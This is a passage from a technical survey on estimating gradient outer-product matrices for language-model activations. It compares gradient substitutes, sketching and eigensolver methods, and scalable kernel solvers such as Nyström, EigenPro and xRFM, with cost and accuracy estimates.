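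The method was compared with others on Mistral-7B at half the original rank. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and LAMA tests factual recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | LAMA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 62.3% | 54.1% |
| Activation variance only | 51.5% | 42.8% |
| Diagonal gradient information | 53.2% | 45.1% |
| Gradient-weighted activations | 54.8% | 46.5% |
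| Shihab and colleagues' method | 57.8% | 50.4% |

All three methods that used gradient information did better than activation variance alone. This suggests that loss gradients identify directions that PCA misses but that matter for recalling facts. The chosen subspaces overlapped by more than 85% across three sources of text, but the overlap fell below 60% with text containing negated facts.

But the derivation has a gap. If x and g are independent with mean zero, their cross-covariance is zero, so the formula that Shihab and colleagues minimise is zero for every projection, even though the quantity they set out to minimise generally isn't. The accuracy gains therefore support their combination of the three covariances, but don't show that the top eigenvectors of the loss gradient's AGOP would do as well.

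The median principal angle between the paper's subspace and the PCA subspace was 45 degrees in layers where activations and gradients were strongly coupled, and 12 degrees in the other layers. Two random subspaces that each contain half the dimensions also have a median principal angle of 45 degrees. If the comparison was at half rank, like the main results, the two methods agreed no better than chance in the strongly coupled layers.

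Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the empirical Fisher matrix does not generally equal the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On a smaller Llama model, their subspaces overlapped with the Hessian's leading eigenvectors by 87% in strongly coupled layers and 72% in the other layers.

### Weights as a substitute for gradients

The second substitute requires no data. It relies on the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture that Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed alongside the RFM. Under this conjecture, if a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, then after training WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP of the rest of the network with respect to that input. Other versions use a power of the AGOP.

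A linear network with two layers shows where a power can come from. Let the output be AWx, with both matrices trained by very small gradient steps from a starting point near zero. Training then keeps AᵀA approximately equal to WWᵀ. The Jacobian is AW, so

JᵀJ = WᵀAᵀAW = WᵀWWᵀW = (WᵀW)².

In this case WᵀW is the square root of the AGOP, which has the same eigenvectors.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the correlation between the entries of the two matrices in fully connected networks. For the first layer of networks trained on four face-image tasks, the correlations were 0.993, 0.970, 0.998 and 0.991. For 121 tabular datasets, they used networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. The median correlations were above 0.85. They also proved the ansatz for certain simplified training procedures, including one in which the layer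 being trained starts at zero.

A high correlation between entries does not guarantee that the subspaces agree. Suppose two matrices share a top eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, but their second eigenvectors, each with eigenvalue 0.2, are perpendicular. The cosine between the flattened matrices is still 0.96.

Where the ansatz holds, it saves most of the computation. For the MLP in Llama 3.1 70B, computing WᵀW for one 28,672-by-8,192 input matrix takes 3.8 × 10¹² operations, about 36,000 times fewer than the backward pass. But the ansatz applies to an input that affects the output only through W, so changing the input in a direction that W maps to zero can't change the output.

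The residual stream has no single matrix of this kind. In a Llama layer, three attention matrices and two MLP matrices take their input from the stream, after normalisation. The stream also continues past the layer, so a direction that all five matrices map to zero can still affect the output through later layers. An activation 40 layers from the end is followed by 200 such matrices and the final matrix U. The gradient with respect to the stream sums the contributions from all these paths, so its outer product includes cross terms between different paths. Summing WᵀW over the matrices would omit those terms and would not account for how much each path affects the output.

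### Measured gradient spectra

The number of tokens needed for a stable estimate depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of G fall. The closest published measurements are of other gradients. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) reports activation and gradient spectra for language models with up to 3.57 billion parameters. The gradients are taken with respect to the attention output matrix in the final block, one per validation sequence. Architectural changes altered the two spectra partly independently, so one can't reliably predict a gradient spectrum from the activations.

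These gradients contain the residual stream's gradients. The model adds the output of the attention matrix W_O to the stream, so the gradient with respect to that output equals gₜ, the gradient with respect to the stream just after the addition. If aₜ is the input to W_O at position t, the weight gradient for a sequence is Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ. Because this gradient combines each gₜ with aₜ and sums over positions, its spectrum doesn't determine that of G. Liu and colleagues also found that choosing a different weight matrix changed the detailed shape of the gradient spectrum.

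*Spectra* (2026), which studies optimisers for language model training, describes a few dominant directions followed by a long tail. The dominant directions mainly reflect common linguistic structure, while the tail contains finer differences in meaning that depend on context. If gradients in the residual stream have the same shape, the model's top eigenvectors may be easy to estimate but carry little information about any particular concept.

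The experiments of Bushnaq and colleagues support the same conclusion. They scale the activations to unit variance in every direction before computing the AGOP with respect to the next layer, so their directions are not exactly the eigenvectors of G. In GPT-2 small, sequence position explained about 97% of the variance along the first four directions. The later directions they inspected were no easier to interpret than principal components. Using the final layer instead of the next one gave similar results on two smaller transformers.

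The method worked better on small image classifiers, where it found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it failed on language models because the models represent more features than they have dimensions, so no set of d perpendicular directions could separate all the features.

A pilot run can measure the spectrum of G for a specific model and layer. With 20,000 tokens, the forward and backward passes through the 70B model take about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 37 seconds of GPU time at the rate above. Comparing the leading subspaces of G computed on each half of the text shows whether more tokens are needed. Each sequence should stay within one half, because gradients from the same sequence are not independent.

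## What do sketches and iterative eigensolvers save, and what do they lose?

The exact shortcuts don't help with the previous section's example, a million gradients from one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at width 8,192. The dense route takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, nearly all of them to add up the outer products. Computing only the top few eigenvectors can take far fewer operations, but the results have some error.

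The size of that error depends mostly on how fast the eigenvalues of G fall. This section compares the methods on two invented spectra. In the fast-decaying spectrum, the j-th eigenvalue is 1/j², and the first ten eigenvalues make up 94% of the total. In the slow-decaying one, the j-th eigenvalue is 1/j, and the first ten make up 31%.

### Averaging fewer gradients

The simplest approximation is to compute gradients at m randomly chosen points and average their outer products. It is also the one that removes most of the language model's computation, because the program skips the other backward passes.

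Its error is ordinary sampling error. For independent Gaussian gradients, a first-order calculation gives the mean squared sine of the angle between the estimated and true top eigenvectors as

(1/m) Σⱼ μ₁μⱼ / (μ₁ − μⱼ)², summed over j > 1.

The sum is about 0.89 for the fast spectrum and 11.2 for the slow one.

| Gradients averaged | Typical angle, fast spectrum | Typical angle, slow spectrum |
|---|---|---|
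| 200 | 3.8° | 14° |
| 10,000 | 0.5° | 1.9° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05° | 0.2° |

Using 10,000 gradients instead of a million saves 99% of the backward passes but makes the angle ten times as large. Gradients from the same sequence are not independent, so real text requires more gradients than the table shows.

If the gradients already exist and only memory is short, a program can sample them with probability proportional to their squared length and then rescale them, a standard scheme described in *Frequent Directions* (Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues, 2015). The rescaled gradients all have the same length, so the factor L²/μ₁ in the sample-size formula of Holodnak and colleagues falls to its smallest possible value, the effective rank. One very long gradient therefore no longer increases the number of samples. But the program has to know the length of every gradient before it samples, so the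 scheme saves no backward passes.

### Randomised singular value decomposition

Multiplying a random vector by G turns it towards the leading eigenvectors, because G scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. *Finding structure with randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2009) surveys and extends algorithms that do this to a block of random vectors. The method has four steps when applied to the AGOP.

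1. Choose a number of columns ℓ, equal to the number of eigenvectors wanted plus a few extra. Fill a d-by-ℓ matrix Ω with independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Compute Y = GΩ. This doesn't require G itself, because each gradient g simply adds g(gᵀΩ)/n to Y.
3. Orthonormalise the columns of Y to get a d-by-ℓ matrix Q.
4. Average the ℓ-by-ℓ matrices (Qᵀg)(Qᵀg)ᵀ over all gradients, which gives QᵀGQ. If w is an eigenvector of this small matrix, Qw approximates an eigenvector of G.

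Halko and colleagues find that five or ten extra columns often give excellent results. The following bound shows why extra columns help. Split ℓ into k + p in any way that leaves p at least 2. The mean squared tangent of the angle between the true top eigenvector and the column space of Y is then at most

(1/(p − 1)) Σⱼ (μⱼ/μ₁)², summed over j > k.

Some combination of the random columns cancels eigenvectors 2 to k, and the p spare columns allow its coefficients to be small. The split is used only in the proof, so one can choose whichever k gives the smallest bound. With 20 columns, the bound corresponds to an angle of 0.3 degrees for the fast spectrum and 6 degrees for the slow one. With 200 columns, the angles are 0.003 and 0.6 degrees.

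A second multiplication by G squares the eigenvalue ratios, which turns the slow spectrum into the fast one. Twenty columns then reach 0.3 degrees on the slow spectrum too, but this requires another pass over all the gradients.

Step 4 adds some error when it picks a vector from the column space. A program can check the result with one more product, Gv. Let v be the computed unit vector, θ = vᵀGv, and r = Gv − θv the residual. The sine of the angle between v and the true eigenvector is at most ‖r‖/δ, where δ is the distance from θ to the nearest other eigenvalue of G. This is a form of the Davis–Kahan bound that needs no estimate of the whole matrix. On the slow spectrum, δ is about 0.5 for the top eigenvector, so a residual of length 0.01 limits the angle to about 1.1 degrees.

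Steps 2 and 4 each need every gradient, so the program has to store 33 GB of gradients or run the language model twice. Halko and colleagues also discuss methods that read the data only once. For a matrix such as G, which has no negative eigenvalues, Y and Ω are enough to form the estimate

Ĝ = Y(ΩᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀ.

It equals G, up to rounding, if G has rank ℓ. The inverse can magnify rounding errors when the smallest eigenvalues are tiny. A second pass usually gives better eigenvectors.

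Work on optimisation provides some evidence that approximate leading eigenvectors can be good enough. In *Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization*, DePavia, Cruzado and colleagues (2025) compute the outer-product matrix of a training loss with respect to the network's parameters, rather than its inputs. They rotate the parameters into the eigenvectors of this matrix before applying optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each coordinate. The first layer of one network, which classifies images of clothing, has 78,400 weights, so its dense matrix would take 24.6 GB. They use randomised singular value decomposition to find between 50 and 2,000 leading eigenvectors. Even 50 improved progress per pass through the data, and around 1,000 gave the best trade-off in running time.

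They also found a benefit with 1% as many gradients as parameters. For that network, this is about 800 gradients, few enough to compute the exact Gram matrix.

For a much larger image classifier, a 34-layer residual network, DePavia and colleagues split the parameters into blocks and use the same rotation for all the convolutional kernels in a layer. The standard optimiser took a median of 5.66 hours to reach a chosen validation loss. A single rotation at the start reduced this to 4.14 hours, and recomputing the rotation every epoch reduced it to 3.62. These times include estimating the eigenvectors, so the rotations saved time overall. But they measure only training speed, and an optimiser may tolerate errors in an eigenvector's direction that would make it unusable as a concept vector.

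### Frequent Directions

Frequent Directions reads each gradient once and keeps only a small matrix B, chosen so that BᵀB stays close to JᵀJ. *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2012) adapted it from an algorithm that finds the most common items in a stream using a limited number of counters. When that algorithm runs out of counters, it lowers all of them by the same amount until one is free. Frequent Directions lowers the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors in the same way.

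The faster version that Ghashami and colleagues give works as follows.

1. Start with a matrix B of 2ℓ empty rows, and write each new gradient into an empty row.
2. When B is full, compute its singular value decomposition and replace its rows with perpendicular rows whose lengths are the singular values.
3. Subtract the ℓ-th largest squared singular value from all the squared singular values, and set any negative results to zero. This empties at least ℓ + 1 rows.
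4. Continue with the next gradient.

The slower version keeps only ℓ rows and shrinks them after every gradient. With ℓ = 2, suppose the gradients are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0). The second gradient fills B, whose squared singular values are 9 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each leaves the single row (√8, 0). The third gradient points the same way, so the two rows merge into (√17, 0) and nothing more is lost. The exact JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 18 and 1, while BᵀB has entries 17 and 0.

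Subtracting from every direction prevents a large early gradient from permanently blocking a more common direction. Suppose a program kept one row and, given two perpendicular rows, dropped the shorter without subtracting anything from the other. If the first gradient were (1.1, 0) and the next thousand were all (0, 1), it would drop every new gradient and finish with (1.1, 0), which is perpendicular to the true top eigenvector. Frequent Directions shrinks the first row to length √0.21 when the second gradient arrives, so the third gradient replaces it.

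The guarantee follows from the same idea. A subtraction of δ removes at least ℓδ from the total squared length of the rows, but at most δ from any one direction. The total is limited, so no direction can lose much. For every unit vector x and every k below ℓ, Ghashami and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ ‖Jx‖² − ‖Bx‖² ≤ ‖J − Jₖ‖²_F / (ℓ − k),

where Jₖ is the best rank-k approximation to J and the squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by n and writing Ĝ = BᵀB/n, the largest possible error in G is the sum of its eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by ℓ − k. There is no randomness, so the bound holds for every dataset and every order of the gradients. They also prove that no algorithm with this guarantee can use less memory than order dℓ.

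At d = 8,192, a sketch with ℓ = 200 rows takes 6.6 MB, compared with 268 MB for G. The faster version needs twice as many rows while it runs, which take 13 MB.

The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the angle between the eigenvectors of Ĝ and those of G in terms of the error in Ĝ. If the error is at most Δ, the sine of this angle is at most 2Δ divided by the eigengap. This bound can be halved here because Ĝ is below G by between 0 and Δ in every direction. Adding (Δ/2)I to Ĝ reduces the largest possible error to Δ/2 without changing its eigenvectors, so the sine is at most Δ divided by the eigengap.

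| Spectrum | Best k | Bound Δ | Largest angle, first eigenvector | Largest angle, top three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 1/j² | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.008° | 0.12° |
| Slow, 1/j | 30 | 0.033 | 3.8° | 23° |

A still slower spectrum, with eigenvalues 1/√j, gives Δ = 0.90. Its first eigengap is only 0.29, so the bound allows any angle.

Whether these angles matter depends on the sampling error. With a million gradients from the fast spectrum, the top eigenvector is typically off by about 0.05 degrees, so a further 0.008 degrees from the sketch hardly matters. On the slow spectrum the sampling error is 0.2 degrees, and the sketch may add 3.8 degrees, nearly 20 times as much. Averaging only about 2,600 gradients would typically give the same 3.8-degree error. Lowering the guarantee to 0.2 degrees would take about 2,200 rows, which occupy 144 MB with the doubled buffer, more than half the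 size of the dense matrix.

The actual error is usually smaller than the bound. Ghashami and colleagues tested Frequent Directions on synthetic matrices with 10,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which combined a signal in 10 to 50 dimensions with noise, and found it much more accurate than its guarantee. They compared it with three random methods: row sampling, random combinations of rows, and a hashing method that adds each row to one of ℓ totals with a random sign. Frequent Directions' guaranteed maximum error in approximating the matrix corresponding to JᵀJ was lower than the measured error of all three. With small sketches, the random methods had larger errors on this measure than a sketch of all zeros.

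A program can also compute an upper bound on the error in G for the data it read, by adding up the amounts it subtracts and dividing by n. The Davis–Kahan bound can use the eigengaps of either G or Ĝ, so this error bound and the eigenvalues of Ĝ are enough to bound the angle without forming G.

Sketches of separate datasets can be combined by stacking their rows and shrinking the result once more, and the guarantee still holds. Several GPUs can therefore each process part of the text and exchange only a few megabytes at the end.

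### Lanczos and LOBPCG

The Lanczos algorithm finds leading eigenvectors of G from a series of products Gv, which can be computed as Jᵀ(Jv)/n without forming G. The vector Jv contains the slope of the predictor along v at each data point, and multiplying it by Jᵀ sums the gradients, weighted by those slopes.

1. Start with a random unit vector.
2. Multiply the latest vector by G.
3. Subtract the result's components along all earlier vectors and scale what is left to length one. This is the next vector.
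4. After s products, use the first s vectors as a basis. In this basis G becomes an s-by-s tridiagonal matrix, whose top eigenvectors convert back into approximate eigenvectors of G.

In exact arithmetic, step 3 needs to subtract only the last two components, because the others are already zero. Rounding errors make the others nonzero, so practical programs repeat the full subtraction or restart from time to time.

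Lanczos converges quickly when the first eigenvalue is well separated. At width 8,192, a random starting vector typically has a cosine of about 0.011 with the top eigenvector. From that start, the standard convergence bound guarantees that the basis contains a vector within 0.06 degrees of the top eigenvector after six products on the fast spectrum and eight on the slow one. It guarantees the same accuracy after 11 products even on the 1/√j spectrum, for which a 200-row Frequent Directions sketch guarantees nothing.

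With the million gradients in memory, each product takes 3.3 × 10¹⁰ operations, so eight products take about 500 times fewer operations than the dense route. But the products must run one after another, and each must use the same gradients. Halko and colleagues note that for a given number of operations, these methods are sometimes more accurate than randomised singular value decomposition, but the randomised method is more stable and can do its products in parallel.

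Lanczos is also useful when the predictor is the language model itself. Suppose the output is the vector of all next-token logits at the last token of each prompt, so that J has 128,256 rows per prompt. Forward-mode differentiation, which carries a change in the activation forward through the model, gives Jv in one pass, and one backward pass then gives Jᵀ(Jv). Averaging this result over prompts gives the exact product Gv for all the logits, without random output vectors. To weight the logits as the Fisher information matrix does, a program can multiply Jv by that weighting before the backward pass.

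Each product takes an ordinary forward pass, a forward-mode pass and a backward pass, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations for prompts totalling a million tokens. Eight products take 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, over 300 times fewer than the exact method needs for its 8,192 backward passes, but 12 times as many as one forward and one backward pass with a random output vector. This approach is therefore most useful on a small set of prompts, where the noise from random output vectors would be largest.

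An iterative method that starts from a single vector converges slowly when eigenvalues are nearly equal, and in exact arithmetic it can find only one eigenvector for a repeated eigenvalue. LOBPCG, short for locally optimal block preconditioned conjugate gradient, works on several vectors at once. At each step it picks the best new estimates from the span of the current estimates, their residuals and the directions of the previous step. For k eigenvectors, each step requires one product of G with k vectors and the solution of an eigenproblem of size at most 3k, and memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. An optional preconditioner, which is an approximate inverse, speeds up convergence, but there is no obvious choice of one for the AGOP.

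Both solvers can also work on a dense G that is already in memory. At width 8,192, thirty matrix-vector products with G take 4 × 10⁹ operations, compared with 4.9 × 10¹² for the full eigendecomposition. For an RFM with M = G, using either solver avoids the full eigendecomposition, which is the largest step. If M is a fractional power of G, a solver that returns only a few eigenvectors gives the RFM loop a truncated version of M.

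### Measuring a few directional derivatives

All of these methods assume that a program can compute gradients. Older simulation software often can't, and has to estimate them by changing each input slightly and running the simulation again. With d inputs, this takes d + 1 runs per point. In *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching*, Constantine, Eftekhari and Wakin (2015) instead draw k new random directions for every point and measure the slope along each, which takes k + 1 runs.

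Their first method uses only the measured slopes to project each gradient onto the span of its k random directions, then averages the outer products of the projections. The theory they borrow assumes that the vectors follow a Gaussian model. They see no reason to expect this of gradients, so they test the method numerically. A symmetry argument suggests that the model isn't essential. For a uniformly random projection P, the average of P(ggᵀ)P must be a multiple of ggᵀ plus a multiple of the identity, since no direction other than g is special. Averaging over many points gives aG + bI for some positive a and b. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as G but different eigenvalues.

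With few points, noise is the main difficulty. Twenty random directions at width 8,192 capture on average only 0.24% of a gradient's squared length.

The second method assumes that the gradient matrix is close to a matrix of low rank r, with r below k. It looks for the rank-r matrix that best matches all the measured slopes. If one factor of this matrix is held fixed, solving for the other is a least-squares problem, so the algorithm alternates between the two, starting from the first method's answer.

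Constantine, Eftekhari and Wakin ran two experiments, each repeated 20 times with new random directions, and used the result from full gradients as the ground truth. The first used 200 points, r = 4 and a quadratic function of 10 variables with a large gap after the third eigenvalue. The low-rank method did better than the projection method once there were more than four measurements per point. With five, it would need 1,200 function evaluations instead of the 2,200 needed for full gradients.

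The second experiment used a differential equation with 100 random parameters, 300 points and r = 8. One direction dominated. The error fell sharply only when the number of measurements per point exceeded 50. The next number tested was 70, which requires 21,300 evaluations instead of 30,300, or 30% fewer.

Gradient sketching is rarely worthwhile for a language model, because one backward pass computes all 8,192 components of a gradient with about as much computation as one forward pass. Sketching makes sense only if the software that runs the model can add a vector to an activation but can't backpropagate. If the required number of measurements grew in proportion to the width, as the second experiment might suggest, each prompt would need over 4,000 forward passes.

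### When a sketch is worth using

The table compares the methods for a million gradients at width 8,192. The operation counts exclude running the language model, which takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations for one forward and one backward pass over a million tokens.

| Method | Passes over the gradients | Operations | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense G and full eigendecomposition | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 268 MB, plus workspace |
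| Average of 2,600 gradients, exact Gram route | 1, over 0.3% of them | 3 × 10¹¹ | 112 MB |
| Randomised, 20 columns | 2 | 1 × 10¹² | 1.3 MB |
| Frequent Directions, ℓ = 200 | 1 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 13 MB |
| Lanczos, 8 products | 8 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 MB |

None of the sketches saves much for one matrix at the width of the residual stream. At 10 trillion operations per second, accumulating G takes 13 seconds, while the forward and backward passes take about half an hour at the rate used earlier. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* likewise judges the eigendecomposition negligible compared with computing the gradients, for simulators with up to thousands of inputs. A method that needs a second pass over the gradients can be slower than the dense method.

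Frequent Directions also does a lot of arithmetic, because it repeatedly decomposes a matrix, which has 400 rows when ℓ = 200. At width 4,096, it then takes about 26 million operations per gradient, compared with 34 million for adding a dense outer product. The dense update would probably still run faster, because it is a plain matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very efficiently. In experiments by Ghashami and colleagues, unoptimised code on a six-core processor took about three minutes to sketch 100,000 rows of length 10,000 with ℓ = 100. At the rate above, a GPU would add up the dense outer products of those rows in two seconds.

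The memory saving matters when a program must hold many matrices at once. Dense matrices for all 80 layers of the 70B model take 21.5 GB, but two 80 GB GPUs have only 20 GB left after loading the model's weights, and intermediate activations need some of that. Eighty Frequent Directions sketches with their buffers take 1 GB. If a researcher wants a separate AGOP for each of 20 kinds of text, and the text arrives mixed, the dense matrices take 430 GB and the sketches take 21 GB.

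Sketching saves even more when layers are concatenated. The dense matrix for all 80 residual streams of the 70B model takes 1.7 TB, and adding up a million outer products takes 8.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, about six times as many as the backward pass. Frequent Directions with ℓ = 200 takes 1 GB and 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. This makes the computation practical, but the sketch's accuracy still depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall.

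No published test appears to compare the eigenvectors of a sketched AGOP with those of the exact one on language model activations. Such a test would be easy to run, because the dense matrix for a single layer fits on one GPU. A researcher could run the resampling test described earlier at a few layers and use the results to choose ℓ for the rest. Concatenated activations would need a separate check, since their spectrum may fall more slowly than any single layer's.

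## What happens to the kernel solve as the number of samples grows?

Sketching reduces the work on the gradients, but an RFM has to fit a predictor before it can compute them. For n samples, the memory for an exact fit grows as n², and the number of operations in its solve grows as n³.

### Labels for prompts and labels for tokens

Datasets for probes trained on whole prompts are rarely large enough for this to matter. Someone has to write or collect a prompt for every label, so they usually have hundreds or thousands of examples. The 12,051 HaluEval examples in *Aggregate and conquer* are a large set by this standard.

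Labeling each token rather than each prompt turns a 50-token prompt into 50 training points instead of one. The labels might mark which words of an answer belong to a false claim.

| Training data | n | Kernel matrix | Operations for a direct solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, one label each | 400 | 0.6 MB | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 64 prompts of 115 tokens | 7,360 | 0.2 GB | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| HaluEval, one label per example | 12,051 | 0.6 GB | 5.8 × 10¹¹ |
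| 1,400 prompts of 50 tokens | 70,000 | 20 GB | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens | 1,000,000 | 4 TB | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |

As the number of samples grows, the kernel solve runs out of GPU memory before it becomes too slow. At 10 trillion operations per second, the solve takes 11 seconds for 70,000 samples and about nine hours for a million, but the kernel matrix for a million samples takes 4 TB, which no single GPU can hold. *xRFM* calls direct solvers intractable from about 70,000 samples because they need more than 40 GB of GPU memory. At that size, the kernel matrix and one copy of it for the factorisation already take 39 GB.

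At width 4,096, the solve takes n³/3 operations, more than all the other steps in a round combined once n passes about 13d, or 53,000 points. With fewer points, computing distances and gradients takes more operations than the solve. A full round with 70,000 points takes about 20 seconds at the rate above. At that speed, the earlier tuning plan of 30 settings with eight rounds each would take 80 minutes per layer, or 41 hours for the 31 layers of one concept.

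The simplest remedy is to train on fewer tokens. For linear RFMs whose inputs have equal variance in all directions, Cheng and colleagues prove that the error in the feature matrix shrinks like √(d/n) at every round. Cutting a million points to 70,000 would make that error about 3.8 times as large. Real activations don't meet the equal-variance condition, and tokens from the same prompt are not independent. Because of this dependence, 70,000 tokens spread over 20,000 prompts are probably more informative than every token of 1,400 prompts.

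### Nyström centres and Falkon

The Nyström approximation uses the labels of all n points but builds the predictor from only m of them, called centres:

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ K(x, cⱼ).

Let K_nm be the n-by-m matrix of similarities between points and centres, and K_mm the matrix of similarities among the centres. Minimising the same squared error and penalty as before gives

(K_nmᵀK_nm + λK_mm) β = K_nmᵀy,

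which has m unknowns instead of n. A program can compute K_nm a few rows at a time, add their contribution to the m-by-m matrix, and discard them. With a million points and 10,000 centres, the m-by-m matrix takes 0.4 GB. The fit takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations at width 4,096, some 1,900 times fewer than the exact one.

According to *Upgrading survival models with CARE* (2025), the approximation increases bias because it restricts the fit to a smaller set of functions. Theory suggests that m should typically be on the order of the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues of the kernel matrix that exceed λ.

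In *FALKON*, Rudi, Carratino and Rosasco (2017) solve the Nyström system iteratively, using a preconditioner so that the iteration converges in few steps. They show that this reaches optimal statistical accuracy with memory of order n and time of order n√n, using about √n centres. In practice people use far more centres. *Kernel methods through the roof* (2020), which describes a GPU version of Falkon, lists runs with 30,000 to 120,000.

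Counts like n√n usually treat computing one kernel entry as a single operation, but at width 4,096 it takes about 8,000. If K_nm doesn't fit in memory, an iterative solver must recompute all its entries at every step. Over 20 steps, that takes more operations than building the m-by-m system once, unless there are more than about 150,000 centres. For activations, Falkon's iteration therefore saves operations mainly when K_nm fits in memory. The iteration is still numerically safer, because forming K_nmᵀK_nm magnifies rounding errors.

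### EigenPro

EigenPro uses gradient descent to solve for the coefficients. For the system Kα = y, each plain gradient step subtracts η(Kα − y) from α. This multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue σ by 1 − ησ, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size η. If the eigenvalues range from 1,000 down to 1 and η = 1/1,000, the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 falls by 0.1% per step. Reducing that error to 1% of its initial size takes about 4,600 steps.

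*Diving into the shallows* (2017) introduced a preconditioner that shortens the steps only along the top eigenvectors, as if their eigenvalues were no larger than the next eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 10, the step size η can rise to 1/10, and the same reduction takes 44 steps.

Later versions changed how the method uses memory and centres. EigenPro 2 estimates the top eigenvectors from a random subsample. EigenPro 3, from *Toward Large Kernel Models* (2023), lets the predictor use p centres that need not be training points. A gradient step then adds terms outside the span of the centres' kernel functions, and the algorithm has to project them back onto that span. *Fast training of large kernel models with delayed projections* (2024) identifies this projection as the part of EigenPro 3 that takes the most computation, since it follows every step and the computation grows with p². EigenPro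 4 projects less often, which reduces the growth to order p.

None of these versions needs the full n-by-n matrix in memory. But if all million points are centres, every pass over the data computes 10¹² kernel entries. At width 4,096, each pass takes 8.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 14 minutes at the rate above, and an RFM needs several passes in every round.

For large tables, Beaglehole and colleagues fitted a standard RFM directly to 70,000 random rows and kept the AGOP from the best round. They used EigenPro 2 only to fit the final predictor to all the data. A researcher who wants concept vectors and no predictor could skip that last step.

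### Randomly pivoted Cholesky

Choosing centres uniformly at random is wasteful when many training points are nearly the same. *Randomly pivoted Cholesky* (2022) gives an algorithm that favours points the existing centres represent badly. With a Laplace kernel, every point starts with a score of 1, and the first centre s is chosen at random. The algorithm then lowers the score of each point x to 1 − K(x, s)² and draws the next centre with probability proportional to the scores. A near-duplicate with K(x, s) = 0.9 gets a score of 0.19, while a distant point with K(x, s) = 0.1 gets 0.99 and is about five times as likely to be chosen next. Choosing r centres from n training points this way and solving for their coefficients takes on the order of nr² operations and requires storing on the order of nr numbers.

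*The fast committor machine* (Aristoff, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) puts this method inside an RFM loop. It estimates the committor, the probability that a physical system starting in state x reaches region B before region A. Each of five rounds picks 1,000 centres, solves for their coefficients, and sums the gradient outer products over all the training points (up to a million).

In one test, only two of the ten coordinates affect the committor. The final feature matrix suppressed the other eight, and its leading eigenvector nearly aligned with the most important coordinate. In a simulation of a small molecule with 30 coordinates, two eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors explained 95% of the variance in the committor, although the reference values came from the same method with 2,000 centres.

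The ten-coordinate test is good evidence that an RFM with an approximate solver can find the right subspace, because the correct subspace was known independently. But the centres outnumbered the coordinates by 100 to 1 in that test and by 33 to 1 in the other test. Even the lower ratio would require about 137,000 centres at width 4,096.

### Splitting the data with a tree

xRFM replaces one large solve with many small ones. It works as follows.

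1. Fit an RFM for one round to a random sample of the data.
2. Take the top eigenvector v of its AGOP and compute vᵀx for every point.
3. Split the data at the median of these values.
4. Repeat with each half until no group is larger than 60,000 points. Fit an exact RFM in each final group, called a leaf.

The tree divides a million points into 32 leaves of 31,250. Each leaf's kernel matrix takes 3.9 GB, and the 32 solves together take 1,024 times fewer operations than one solve on all the points. Because leaves have a maximum size, the total time to fit them is proportional to n. Finding medians at every level of the tree raises the total to n log n. Routing a new point to its leaf takes time of order log n.

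Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with seven other methods on 17 datasets of 70,000 to 500,000 samples. The other methods were neural networks and boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. xRFM had the largest average improvement over a plain neural network on the regression tasks and the second largest on the classification tasks. It had the lowest error on five of the seven regression datasets. It also had the lowest error on three of the ten classification datasets and tied for lowest on one, but it had the highest error of the eight methods on Higgs, a particle physics dataset.

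The results show less clearly whether splitting along the AGOP eigenvector helps. Beaglehole and colleagues also tried splitting along the first principal component, or on a single coordinate chosen as in a random forest. With predictions averaged over nearby leaves, the mean error on the regression datasets was 0.344 with AGOP splits, 0.350 with principal components and 0.341 with single coordinates. Without one dataset on taxi tips, principal components would have done better than the AGOP. On the classification datasets, all three had a mean error of about 0.116.

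All 17 datasets are tabular, and none consists of language model activations. A column in a table, such as a house's longitude, means something by itself, and several of xRFM's options exploit this, including one that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP. A single coordinate of the residual stream generally has no such meaning, so xRFM's advantage may not carry over to activations.

The next table compares the fits for a million points at width 4,096. The counts cover one round and leave out the gradients. The activations take another 16 GB.

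| Method | Operations | Largest other array |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solve on all points | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 TB |
| Direct solve on 70,000 random points | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 20 GB |
| Nyström, 10,000 random centres | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 GB |
| EigenPro, all points as centres, 10 passes | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4 GB, with batches of 1,000 |
| Randomly pivoted Cholesky, 1,000 centres | 1 × 10¹³ | 4 GB |
| Tree with 32 leaves | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 GB |

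### Accurate values, wrong gradients

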